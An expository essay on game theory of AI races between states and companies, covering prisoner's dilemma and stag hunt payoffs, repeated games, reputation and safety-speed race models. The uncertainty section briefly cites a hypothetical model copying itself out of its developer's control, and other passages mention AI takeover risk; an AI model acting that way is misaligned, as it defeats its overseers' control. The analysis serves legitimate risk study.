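# Sustaining cooperation among rivals who expect transformative AI

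## The problem: who must cooperate, and what they do not know

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes economies and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within years. Most writers on the subject have in mind either artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most or all intellectual work, or superintelligence, a system that far exceeds them. Companies and governments that expect transformative AI have to choose between restraint and racing well before it arrives. Restraint means holding their development to an agreed pace or safety standard, and racing means developing as fast as possible whatever others do. Restraint lowers the danger for everybody, but those who practise it may fall behind.

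*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes races between companies, between state-backed companies, and between states. A government can bind two companies by law, but no authority can bind two governments in the same way, so most of the theory treats a pair of states, usually the United States and China, as the hard case.

### Two payoff tables

Suppose A and B each choose between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how the choice looks to someone who favours racing. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

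| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from racing. A therefore does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restrained themselves. Mutual racing is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which no actor gains by departing alone.

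Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the true payoffs look more like those of a stag hunt. The name comes from a story of two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice depends on B. If B restrains itself, A gets 5 from restraint and only 3 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. The game has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both parties prefer mutual restraint.

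The numbers only rank the outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one table to the other in three steps. They first cut the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste raises the danger of misuse, preventive war and AI that escapes control. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Next they cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on everyone else, as proponents of racing expect. Rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Racing alone and mutual restraint are now level at 3. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5, on the ground that cooperation would itself reduce the dangers. This step matters most, because with mutual restraint at 5 the game would be a stag hunt even if racing alone were still worth 4. The result therefore depends heavily on one number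 that they argue for but have not measured.

Other models have a similar dividing line. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, a country that races is more likely to get AGI first but imposes a cost on both countries. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from racing exceeds the shared cost, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if the shared cost is larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and adds sudden "wonder weapons" and preemptive strikes, which make matters worse. In Root's model, too, a danger that both countries share could open the way to cooperation.

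Which game the actors are in makes a large practical difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, a bare promise of restraint is worthless, because each party would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it. Cooperation then requires penalties or rewards that change the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that no realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. If they are right, cooperation is possible only if the race is a stag hunt, which they believe it is.

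In a stag hunt, a party that is sure its rival will cooperate has no reason to cheat, but it is hard to become sure. On the numbers above, A should restrain itself only if it puts the chance of B's restraint above one in three. The worse it is to show restraint while the rival races, the higher that threshold. (Game theorists call the safer of two equilibria "risk dominant".) Abraham and colleagues stress verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, because in every version of their model a country that expects its rival to race will want to race as well.

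Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the coming decade of AI has reportedly been read in US policy circles, thinks that no such assurance is available. In a passage quoted in the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, he argues that breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint, is too easy, and that a state a few months behind might never catch up. His argument rests on both an incentive to break out and a fear that others will. A large enough shared danger removes the incentive but not the fear, particularly when A believes the game is a stag hunt and cannot tell whether B believes the same.

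### Five kinds of uncertainty

The tables assume everybody knows the payoffs. In practice, the actors are ignorant of at least five things, and each kind of ignorance affects cooperation differently.

The rivals do not know when transformative AI will arrive. A laboratory has reason to protect its reputation if it expects to deal with the same competitors for another twenty years, but it may not care if it expects the decisive system in two.

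Nor do they know how dangerous the technology is, and this can determine which game they are in. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, winning is worth W, losing control of the AI is worth −D, the chance of losing control is q, and mutual restraint is worth 0. A party that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so building alone beats mutual restraint when q is below W/(W + D). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at q = 10 percent; if it is only twice as bad, the change comes at 33 percent. According to the post, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 percent or more. Two governments could accept this model and still disagree about which game they are in.

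A state that cannot tell whether it is ahead also cannot tell what incentives it and its rival face. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It finds the temptation to cut corners strongest when the states are nearly level. A state that has a clear lead and fears disaster may prefer to pause, but the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races.

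It is even harder to find out what rivals are doing in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support, in public rhetoric or public evidence on investment, for the view that China was racing to AGI. That is somewhat reassuring, but public evidence would miss a hidden programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also imagine the opposite mistake, in which a state wrongly concludes that its rival is training a frontier system in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at the site.

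Finally, an agreement's terms may stop working as the technology changes. Inspectors can find a very large data centre, so an agreement might limit what companies do there. If better algorithms later make it possible to train the same systems on scattered or smaller machines, the parties could comply fully and still train the systems the agreement was meant to control. Thresholds for dangerous behaviour have a similar weakness. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Developers' present policies contain no explicit trigger for such a case, and it is unclear how alarmed anyone should be.

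These five uncertainties can have opposite effects on cooperation. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed. But doubt about the threshold for catastrophe can destroy restraint, and Mengesha points to climate experiments in which players stopped contributing to a common defence once they no longer knew where that threshold lay.

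### Unknown odds, and the forecasts of 2026

In roulette, nobody knows the next number, but everybody agrees on the odds. Two parties who face this kind of risk can calculate a precaution that suits both. Under deep uncertainty, they have no agreed odds to calculate from. Mengesha argues that plans based on a forecast then tend to fail, because the parties either deadlock over the assumptions or adopt a plan too confidently and the future turns out differently. Mengesha would instead have planners test a policy against hundreds of plausible futures. Parties who cannot agree on probabilities can still tell one another what they would do if a given warning sign appeared.

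Estimates of when AGI will arrive can differ widely. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. He had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reported that DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent amid a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics in late November, many of which had not yet been independently checked. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted an even earlier date, "AGI 2027", and Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that some experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027.

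The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, contrasts with these. The institute asked its standing panel in what year most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), notes that Benaich's forecast doesn't define AGI, whereas the panel's strict definition requires a system to outdo the top tenth of professionals in 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. But Hassabis also sets a high standard, and he still expects AGI some two decades before the panel's median. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and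 that he has proposed to test for it by training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity.

Even when researchers use the same definition of AGI, they disagree widely about when it will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3 percent said AGI already exists, 24.3 percent expected it within two years, 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years, and 3.9 percent thought nobody can build it. The sample was small and the survey ran online, so the exact shares deserve little weight.

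The recent record is a reason to take the laboratories' early dates seriously rather than discount them heavily as salesmanship. Hassabis has acknowledged, however, that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public pay attention. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who expected the slowest progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This record is weaker evidence about AGI itself, which may depend on obstacles that those 18 months did not test.

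*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough estimate of how much of this is deep uncertainty. Across all the questions put to the same institute's panel, about half of the variation in forecasts came from individual experts' stated doubt about their own answers, and about half from disagreement between experts. More candour from each expert would not remove this disagreement. It directly affects negotiation, because a five-year pause covers the whole contest for a party that expects AGI in 2028 but is a modest delay for one that expects it in 2050.

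### Four mechanisms and the evidence for them

Four mechanisms might keep rivals cooperating in these conditions: credible commitments, institutions, reputation and shared norms. A commitment is a promise about future conduct. It is credible if keeping it will still be the maker's best option when the time comes, or if others can force the maker to keep it. Institutions are standing rules and bodies that monitor conduct, enforce terms and revise them. Reputation is a party's record of past behaviour, which rivals use to decide how to treat that party next time. The effect of reputation depends on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that an actor gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. Shared norms are common expectations about how a responsible actor behaves, which each party can use to guess what the others will do.

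Commitments and institutions can change the payoffs, and so might turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Reputation makes today's choice affect tomorrow's payoffs. A norm that carries no penalty does not change a prisoner's dilemma, but it may be enough in a stag hunt, where the parties lack only confidence in one another.

Theory can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but it cannot supply the assumptions. Roussel and colleagues use surveys of experts to put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 15 percent, and a different figure would change their results.

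Unlike historians, experimenters can vary one condition at a time and watch what people do. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round. Without any risk of ruin, two unsafe players would each expect 68 points over the whole game, against 59 for two safe ones, so players face no dilemma. When the experimenters add a risk that unsafe players lose everything, two safe players expect more points than two unsafe ones once that risk passes about 13 percent, and the race becomes a social dilemma. A limit of such experiments is that people playing for points do not fear for their country's survival.

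Historical agreements involved real states and real fear, but there are few of them and they covered different technologies. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries accepted restraint because of a shared danger. Hunter Ash, a commentator quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, replies that a state can build a nuclear weapon and never fire it, whereas people who fear AGI believe that building it is equivalent to firing it.

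The present conduct of AI developers and governments is evidence about the right actors and technology, but the record is short and consists largely of what the actors say about themselves. A company can join a call for a slower pace, as the heads of several did in September 2026, and keep its training schedule unchanged, so its spending and release dates are better evidence of restraint than its statements.

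## Reputation and repeated dealings when the relationship may end

In the payoff tables above, A and B choose only once, but real rivals choose repeatedly. A laboratory decides before each release how much testing to do, and a government decides every year whether to fund secret work. If B can see what A did last time, B can make its own restraint depend on it, and A has to weigh a gain today against worse treatment later. This is the classic way to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and it requires no authority above the two parties. But both must care about their future dealings, which transformative AI may cut short.

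### How much future cooperation needs

The simplest strategy of this kind is grim trigger, under which a party cooperates (shows restraint) until the other first defects (races), and then never cooperates again. Hardly any government would be so unforgiving in practice. But permanent defection is the worst punishment either party can inflict in this game, so if grim trigger cannot keep two parties cooperating every year, no milder threat can.

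Let T be a party's yearly payoff from defecting on a cooperator, R its payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, and S from cooperating with a defector. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Let δ be the discount factor from one year to the next. Cooperation for ever is then worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A party that defects gets T this year and P in every later year, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is an equilibrium if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and hence

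δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Cooperation lasts if the one-off gain from betrayal, T − R, is small enough relative to the yearly loss that follows, R − P. The threat to defect after a betrayal is credible because once both parties expect defection, neither gains by cooperating alone.

*Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, has an example in which two firms bid against each other for a series of projects, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The firms do not know whether there will be another project, so the chance of another one replaces the discount factor. The threshold for that chance is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

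Rivals in AI face a similar doubt. Suppose the arrival of transformative AI would end their relationship, and let h be the hazard rate, the chance that transformative AI arrives this year if it has not already. A party with a patience of 0.95 values a certain payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff this year. Because the relationship may end first, the party's discount factor is 0.95 × (1 − h).

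With T = 5, cooperation requires 0.95 × (1 − h) ≥ 0.5, so h can be as high as 47 percent. If betrayal is worth much more, say T = 20, the threshold rises to 17/19 (about 0.895), and h can be at most about 6 percent.

These figures assume that a defector enjoys its advantage for a full year before the rival responds. If the rival detects and answers a defection within a month, the threshold is still 17/19, because dividing all the payoffs by twelve leaves their ratio unchanged. But the threshold now applies to a monthly discount factor, so the yearly factor only has to reach (17/19)¹², or about 0.263, and cooperation survives a hazard of up to 72 percent a year. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the general rule in continuous time. With a discount rate r and a detection lag Δ, cooperation requires e^(−rΔ) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), so halving the lag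 helps as much as halving the discount rate.

| Payoff from defecting (T) | Time before the rival responds | Highest yearly chance of the shock that cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | One year | 47% |
| 20 | One year | 6% |
| 20 | One month | 72% |

The forecasts in the previous section fall on both sides of the middle row. A party in late 2026 that gives even odds of the shock coming by the end of 2028, and assumes the same chance every year, has an h of about 29 percent. A party whose even-odds year is 2050, the median answer of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has an h of about 3 percent. With T = 20 and a response time of a year, the second party would keep an agreement that the first would break. With a response time of a month, both would keep it, so faster detection can make up for a very large difference in timelines.

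This result depends on several assumptions. The parties know the payoffs and see every defection, with no false alarms. Under grim trigger, a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. The hazard is constant and does not depend on how fast the parties develop AI. With T = 20, S must be below −14. Otherwise the average of T and S would exceed R, and the parties would do better by taking turns betraying each other than by cooperating. The example therefore describes a betrayal that gravely harms the victim. The most important assumption is that the shock wipes out all later payoffs no matter who defected before it.

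### When the parties know the last round

Suppose everybody knows that the shock will come at the end of year ten. In year ten the parties have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In year nine they know that both will defect in year ten whatever they do now, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to year one. This argument, which game theorists call backward induction, rules out cooperation however many rounds the game has, as long as everybody knows which round is the last.

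The argument requires a fixed end date that is common knowledge, meaning that each party knows the date, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that it knows, and so on without limit. Neyman proves in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a very small departure from this condition makes cooperation possible again. In his construction, the players always know the number of rounds to within one and almost always know it exactly. If the relationship instead has the same chance of ending after every round, no round is certain to be the last, so the induction cannot start. Forecasts of transformative AI differ by decades, so rivals are unlikely to race merely because they all know the date. Fearon also attaches little practical importance to last-round effects, for the same reason.

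Cooperation is harder to sustain when the hazard keeps rising. If the yearly chance of the shock climbs towards certainty on a schedule that both parties know, there is some year after which neither would cooperate in the simple game, and backward induction from that year can unravel cooperation in the earlier ones. Cooperation can survive in some other games. *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons* (Bernheim and Dasgupta, 1995) studies games in which the discount factor falls towards zero. For an important class of these games, it gives the exact condition on the discount factor's path under which something better than constant defection can be sustained. Rivals who can choose degrees of restraint may be better able to cooperate than rivals who can only pause or race, because scaling back cooperation can also reduce the temptation to defect.

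It is also dangerous when only one laboratory knows that the relationship is about to end. A laboratory may see from its own results that a decisive system is months away, and so that it is in its last rounds of dealing with its rivals, while they still think the system is years away.

### Doubt about the other party's motives

People often cooperate in laboratory versions of the game even when they know which round is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows that a small doubt about the other player can make this rational. Suppose B thinks there is a small chance, q, that A simply follows tit-for-tat instead of calculating, cooperating first and then copying B's previous move.

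If A is calculating, it now has a reputation to protect. If it defects while B cooperates, B learns that A is not a tit-for-tat player and, by backward induction, both defect from then on. If A behaves like a tit-for-tat player, B has good reason to cooperate. At worst, A betrays B once, and B can defect from then on. If A does follow tit-for-tat, B gets the mutual-cooperation payoff in every remaining round. With many rounds left, even a small q makes B's expected gain from cooperating larger than its loss from a single betrayal, and A benefits from letting B believe it might be a tit-for-tat player.

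The proof gives a figure for "many". Payoffs are scaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. When only one player defects, the defector gets a and the victim gets b. If B has just cooperated and more than (2a − 4b)/q + 2 rounds remain, a calculating A is certain to cooperate. This threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the parties can cooperate in nearly every round.

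For the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a is 2 and b is −0.5. If q is 10 percent, the guarantee holds until 62 rounds remain, or about five years if rounds are monthly. With T = 20 and S = −15, it holds only until 512 rounds remain, or more than 42 years. It would probably never cover rivals with stakes that high. They might still cooperate. Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are loose, and they give a case in which defection should appear only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory on human players and judged that it predicted their behaviour well.

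Kreps and colleagues also consider a case closer to that of AI rivals, in which each party thinks the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, as a player in a stag hunt does. There is then an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. Uncertainty about whether a rival fears the shared danger makes a single choice harder, but in a long series of choices it gives even an unworried government a reason to act as if it were worried. This result is weaker than the one for tit-for-tat because both parties must be uncertain about each other. There are also equilibria without any cooperation, so each party must expect the other to cooperate.

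In all these equilibria, a calculating party behaves exactly like a sincere one until late in the game, so B can't tell from years of good conduct which kind A is. A laboratory's clean record over several ordinary releases is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when it believes the next system will be decisive.

### A shock that rewards the last defector

In the calculations above, everyone loses the same future when the shock comes. Transformative AI might instead give a decisive strategic advantage to a party that defected just before it arrived, and that party would no longer need its rivals' trust. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) raises this objection to agreements between the United States and China. Fear of sanctions and a damaged reputation normally gives a state some reason to keep an agreement, but would hardly deter a state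 that could become dominant by breaking it.

A prize can be added to the condition for cooperation. Suppose that a party collects W if the shock comes in a year when it alone has defected, and that otherwise the shock leaves the parties level, with nothing more to gain from each other. Defection is then worth T + hW in place of T, and cooperation requires

0.95 × (1 − h) ≥ (T + hW − R)/(T + hW − P).

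A higher h now undermines cooperation both by shortening the expected future and by raising the temptation to defect. Let T be 5 again, and let W be 60, the amount mutual cooperation would be worth at this level of patience if it lasted forever. The highest hazard that cooperation can survive then drops from 47 percent a year to 13 percent. If the rival can detect a breakout and cancel its advantage within a month, that limit rises back to about 45 percent.

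When winning brings a lasting advantage, patience can even give rivals a reason to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that rivals may choose war even when neither has misjudged the other, because doing better today means doing better tomorrow. A party that settles shares what is available now and gives up the chance of a permanent lead.

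In a made-up example, two rivals divide 100 a year equally and each spends 5 on arms, so each keeps 45. War would destroy half of this year's 100, and with even odds of victory each would expect 20 after paying for arms. From next year the winner would take the full 100 and need no arms, so each side's expected income would be 50. War therefore lowers each side's expected income by 25 this year and raises it by 5 in every later year. War is the better choice only if the discount factor is above five sixths. Patience thus favors war here, whereas under grim trigger it favors cooperation. The example assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, and a government that dreads total defeat would need better odds to choose war.

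Fearon explains why ordinary retaliation fails when a betrayal shifts the balance of power. Tit-for-tat works if the victim can hit back as hard next year as it can today, but after such a betrayal the victim may be too weak to retaliate.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies Garfinkel and Skaperdas's reasoning to an agreed pause in AI development, where the benefit of a secret advance comes later. Deterrence depends on the response window, the time a party has to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. In the model, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. The window depends on how long the weaker country would need to catch up with a halted leader. That time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months two years later. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of real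 capabilities. On this reasoning, an agreement may become less stable even while both parties fully comply with it.

### Who could still punish the winner

However, the record of who cheated may outlast the shock. Documents, chips and former employees would still exist, and later investigators might have better tools for establishing what happened. If others could then penalize the cheat, the prize would shrink by the expected penalty. In the example with W = 60, an expected penalty of 40 would raise the highest hazard that cooperation can survive from 13 to about 21 percent a year. An expected penalty as large as the prize would bring it back to 47 percent.

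This reply depends on how complete the victory is. A company that wins a race would presumably still be subject to some government's laws and need electricity, suppliers and customers. A state that could impose terms on everyone else would have much less to fear from a bad reputation. The record of a party's conduct also has to be outside that party's control, since a party that can suppress bad reports about itself has little to lose by cheating.

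Rivals also have other partners and audiences before the shock. A laboratory that cheats may lose staff or investors at once, and a government may lose the cooperation of allies that supply its chips. Such losses reduce T itself, so they can deter a party that expects to escape all later punishment. Fearon recalls Robert Keohane's argument that international regimes, the standing rules and organisations in a field such as trade, help by spreading information about conduct and by linking issues, so that a state that cheats on one agreement can lose something on another. But this works only if the audience notices the cheating and cares about it. AI companies have revised and broken their own safety pledges, and if their audiences did not punish them, they would have learned that they can do so with little penalty.

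Forethought proposes to prevent the decisive moment. Two powers would let their resources and capabilities grow in step and would retaliate against any small departure from the agreed balance. This works only if each can observe the other well enough, no single defection can be decisive, and both are patient. Forethought compares the scheme with the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, including the one that restricted missile defences to keep each side vulnerable to the other. It concedes that such a balance could be too fragile. The requirement that no single defection be decisive is the doubtful one for AI, because a sudden jump in capability could leave no small departure to punish.

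### A long future makes bargaining harder

Most of these replies try to increase what the parties stand to lose in the future if cooperation ends. That helps them keep an agreement, but they must first settle on its terms, and Fearon's main argument is that expecting a long future makes this harder. The leader would prefer a pause that freezes present capabilities, and the laggard one that lets it catch up. Even if both prefer either pause to a race, each may hold out for years for the one it favors.

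In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over two possible deals and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the one they choose. While they bargain, both go without the benefits of cooperating, and each waits for the other to give in. If they expect a deal to last, better terms are worth more and a year's delay matters less, so both hold out longer. In one of his examples, the average wait in the slowest equilibrium is one year at a discount rate of 10 percent a year and five years at 2 percent.

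A possible shock has the opposite effect. If the shock would end all gains from the deal, its hazard adds to the discount rate. Adding a hazard of 30 percent a year to the original discount rate of 10 percent cuts the average wait in Fearon's example to three months. Short timelines may therefore hurry rivals into an agreement they will find hard to keep. But if the agreement also settles what each party will own or control after the shock, the stakes outlast the shock, and the parties may bargain as hard as ever.

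Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union both expected to deal with each other for a long time, and the arms race was expensive, so in a simple repeated game they would have looked for ways to stop. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued for holding out because the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. This fits Fearon's account, although he discusses the case only briefly. Matthew Evangelista, who studied the talks, concluded that most American officials simply preferred the race to any agreement they could get.

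Studies of treaty negotiations often find that negotiators worried more about terms than about cheating. Fearon warns that this does not show that cheating is a minor problem. Governments tend to negotiate seriously only where they already expect to be able to enforce the result, so the studies leave out cases in which fear of cheating prevented any talks. Where governments do not expect enforcement to work, his model predicts no talks, talks about monitoring, or vague agreements that they sign for other political purposes.

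## Models of a technology race with a shared risk of disaster

In the repeated games above, the rivals' actions did not affect when the shock came. But in a race to build a dangerous technology, haste can cause a disaster that also hurts whoever caused it. A party that slows down therefore protects itself as well as its rival, so it may choose restraint even if nobody would punish it for racing. Researchers have used several models to study when this self-interest is strong enough to make rivals slow down.

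### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced a model that several later ones build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

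If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with probability 1/n it would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster without any benefit. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Teams are therefore more careful when there are fewer of them (lower n), when they are less hostile (lower e), and when skill matters more relative to lowering safety (higher μ).

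Armstrong and colleagues then asked what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak gambles, because it would probably lose otherwise. If each team knows only its own capability, a reckless team can win only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows the others' capabilities as well, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind, even when both are very capable. This makes public knowledge the most dangerous condition in the first row. In the third row, where the teams are less hostile and skill counts for little, public knowledge is safer than private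 knowledge.

### Luck and the option to wait

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, which makes a small lead extremely valuable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds an element of chance. A state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With m at 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the Armstrong model.

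When m is lower, luck matters more and a state gains less by cutting corners, so risk generally falls. The effect of information also depends on m. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are level compete more recklessly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of two very hostile states, the second effect is larger only when m is above 6. Below that, both states are safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private.

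Early research on the atomic bomb was a race with low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans became secretive and spent much more. Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss the missile race of the late 1950s, in which Soviet boasts led the US Air Force to believe it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state racing because it misjudged its position, but it is weaker evidence for the model, which is about neglected safety rather than the number of weapons.

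Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state's own care then protects it less. If hostility is total, both states' tests matter equally, and neither state knows its capability, then a state that was already taking less than full precautions halves its safety level.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to deploy a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is not far behind deploys early despite the risk, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Helping a laggard can therefore be safer than holding it back, but only when it is very hostile and not far behind.

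Safety research can also increase the danger in their model. Suppose two states would refuse to deploy a weapon with a 20 percent risk of disaster but would deploy it at 15 percent. If engineers cut the risk from 20 to 15 percent, the states deploy the weapon, and the actual risk rises from zero to 15 percent. This effect disappears once the states are already deploying their riskiest technology.

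### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose, at every moment, a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster can strike only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, at a hazard rate that stays level or rises as that firm gets further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

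In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm with capability A earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB) if its rival has capability B. Here α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β how fast it shrinks with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise when they advance together.

Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. They can race, or they can both "pace" by advancing at speed g and never crossing the threshold. Pacing together avoids the danger but cuts each firm's profit growth from α − β to g(α − β), a loss of (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh express the danger as an "effective hazard", the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold as costly as it actually is. Both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)(α − β).

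A firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Its own growth contribution falls by (1 − g)α, and it gets none of the β back because the rival does not slow down. A leader whose rival will always race gains from slowing down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Result |
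|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not |

Below 0.5, even the threat of grim trigger cannot sustain pacing. A firm that breaks away and races for ever faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much, and it already prefers a joint race to pacing. (To prove that the firms must race all the time, and not merely that they cannot pace permanently, Fudenberg and Koh need the firms to be impatient enough as well.)

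In the middle region, each firm would like both to slow down, but neither can make that happen alone. If the firms are level and one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier above the threshold, so the first loses profit without reducing the danger. A leader that slows down gains some safety, but only until its rival catches up.

Fudenberg and Koh work through such a case with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is on the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If it races at once, its expected payoff is 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit rate. If it slows to the speed of safety until its rival catches up, and both then race, its payoff is 0.3396. If the rival instead slows down too after catching up, the leader's payoff is about 0.37. The leader therefore gains by slowing down only if it expects its rival to do the same. How rivals come to share that expectation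 is a question about norms.

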